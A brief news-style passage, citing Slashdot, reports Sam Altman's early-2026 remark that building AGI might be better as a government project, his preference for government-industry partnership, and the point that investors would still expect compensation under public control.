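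According to Slashdot, Altman wrote around the end of February 2026 that it "might be better if building AGI [artificial general intelligence] were a government project". He added that this did not seem very likely on the current trajectory and that he favored a close partnership between governments and AI companies. If a company agreed to public control, the government would avoid a lawsuit over seizure, but the company's investors would still expect to be paid.
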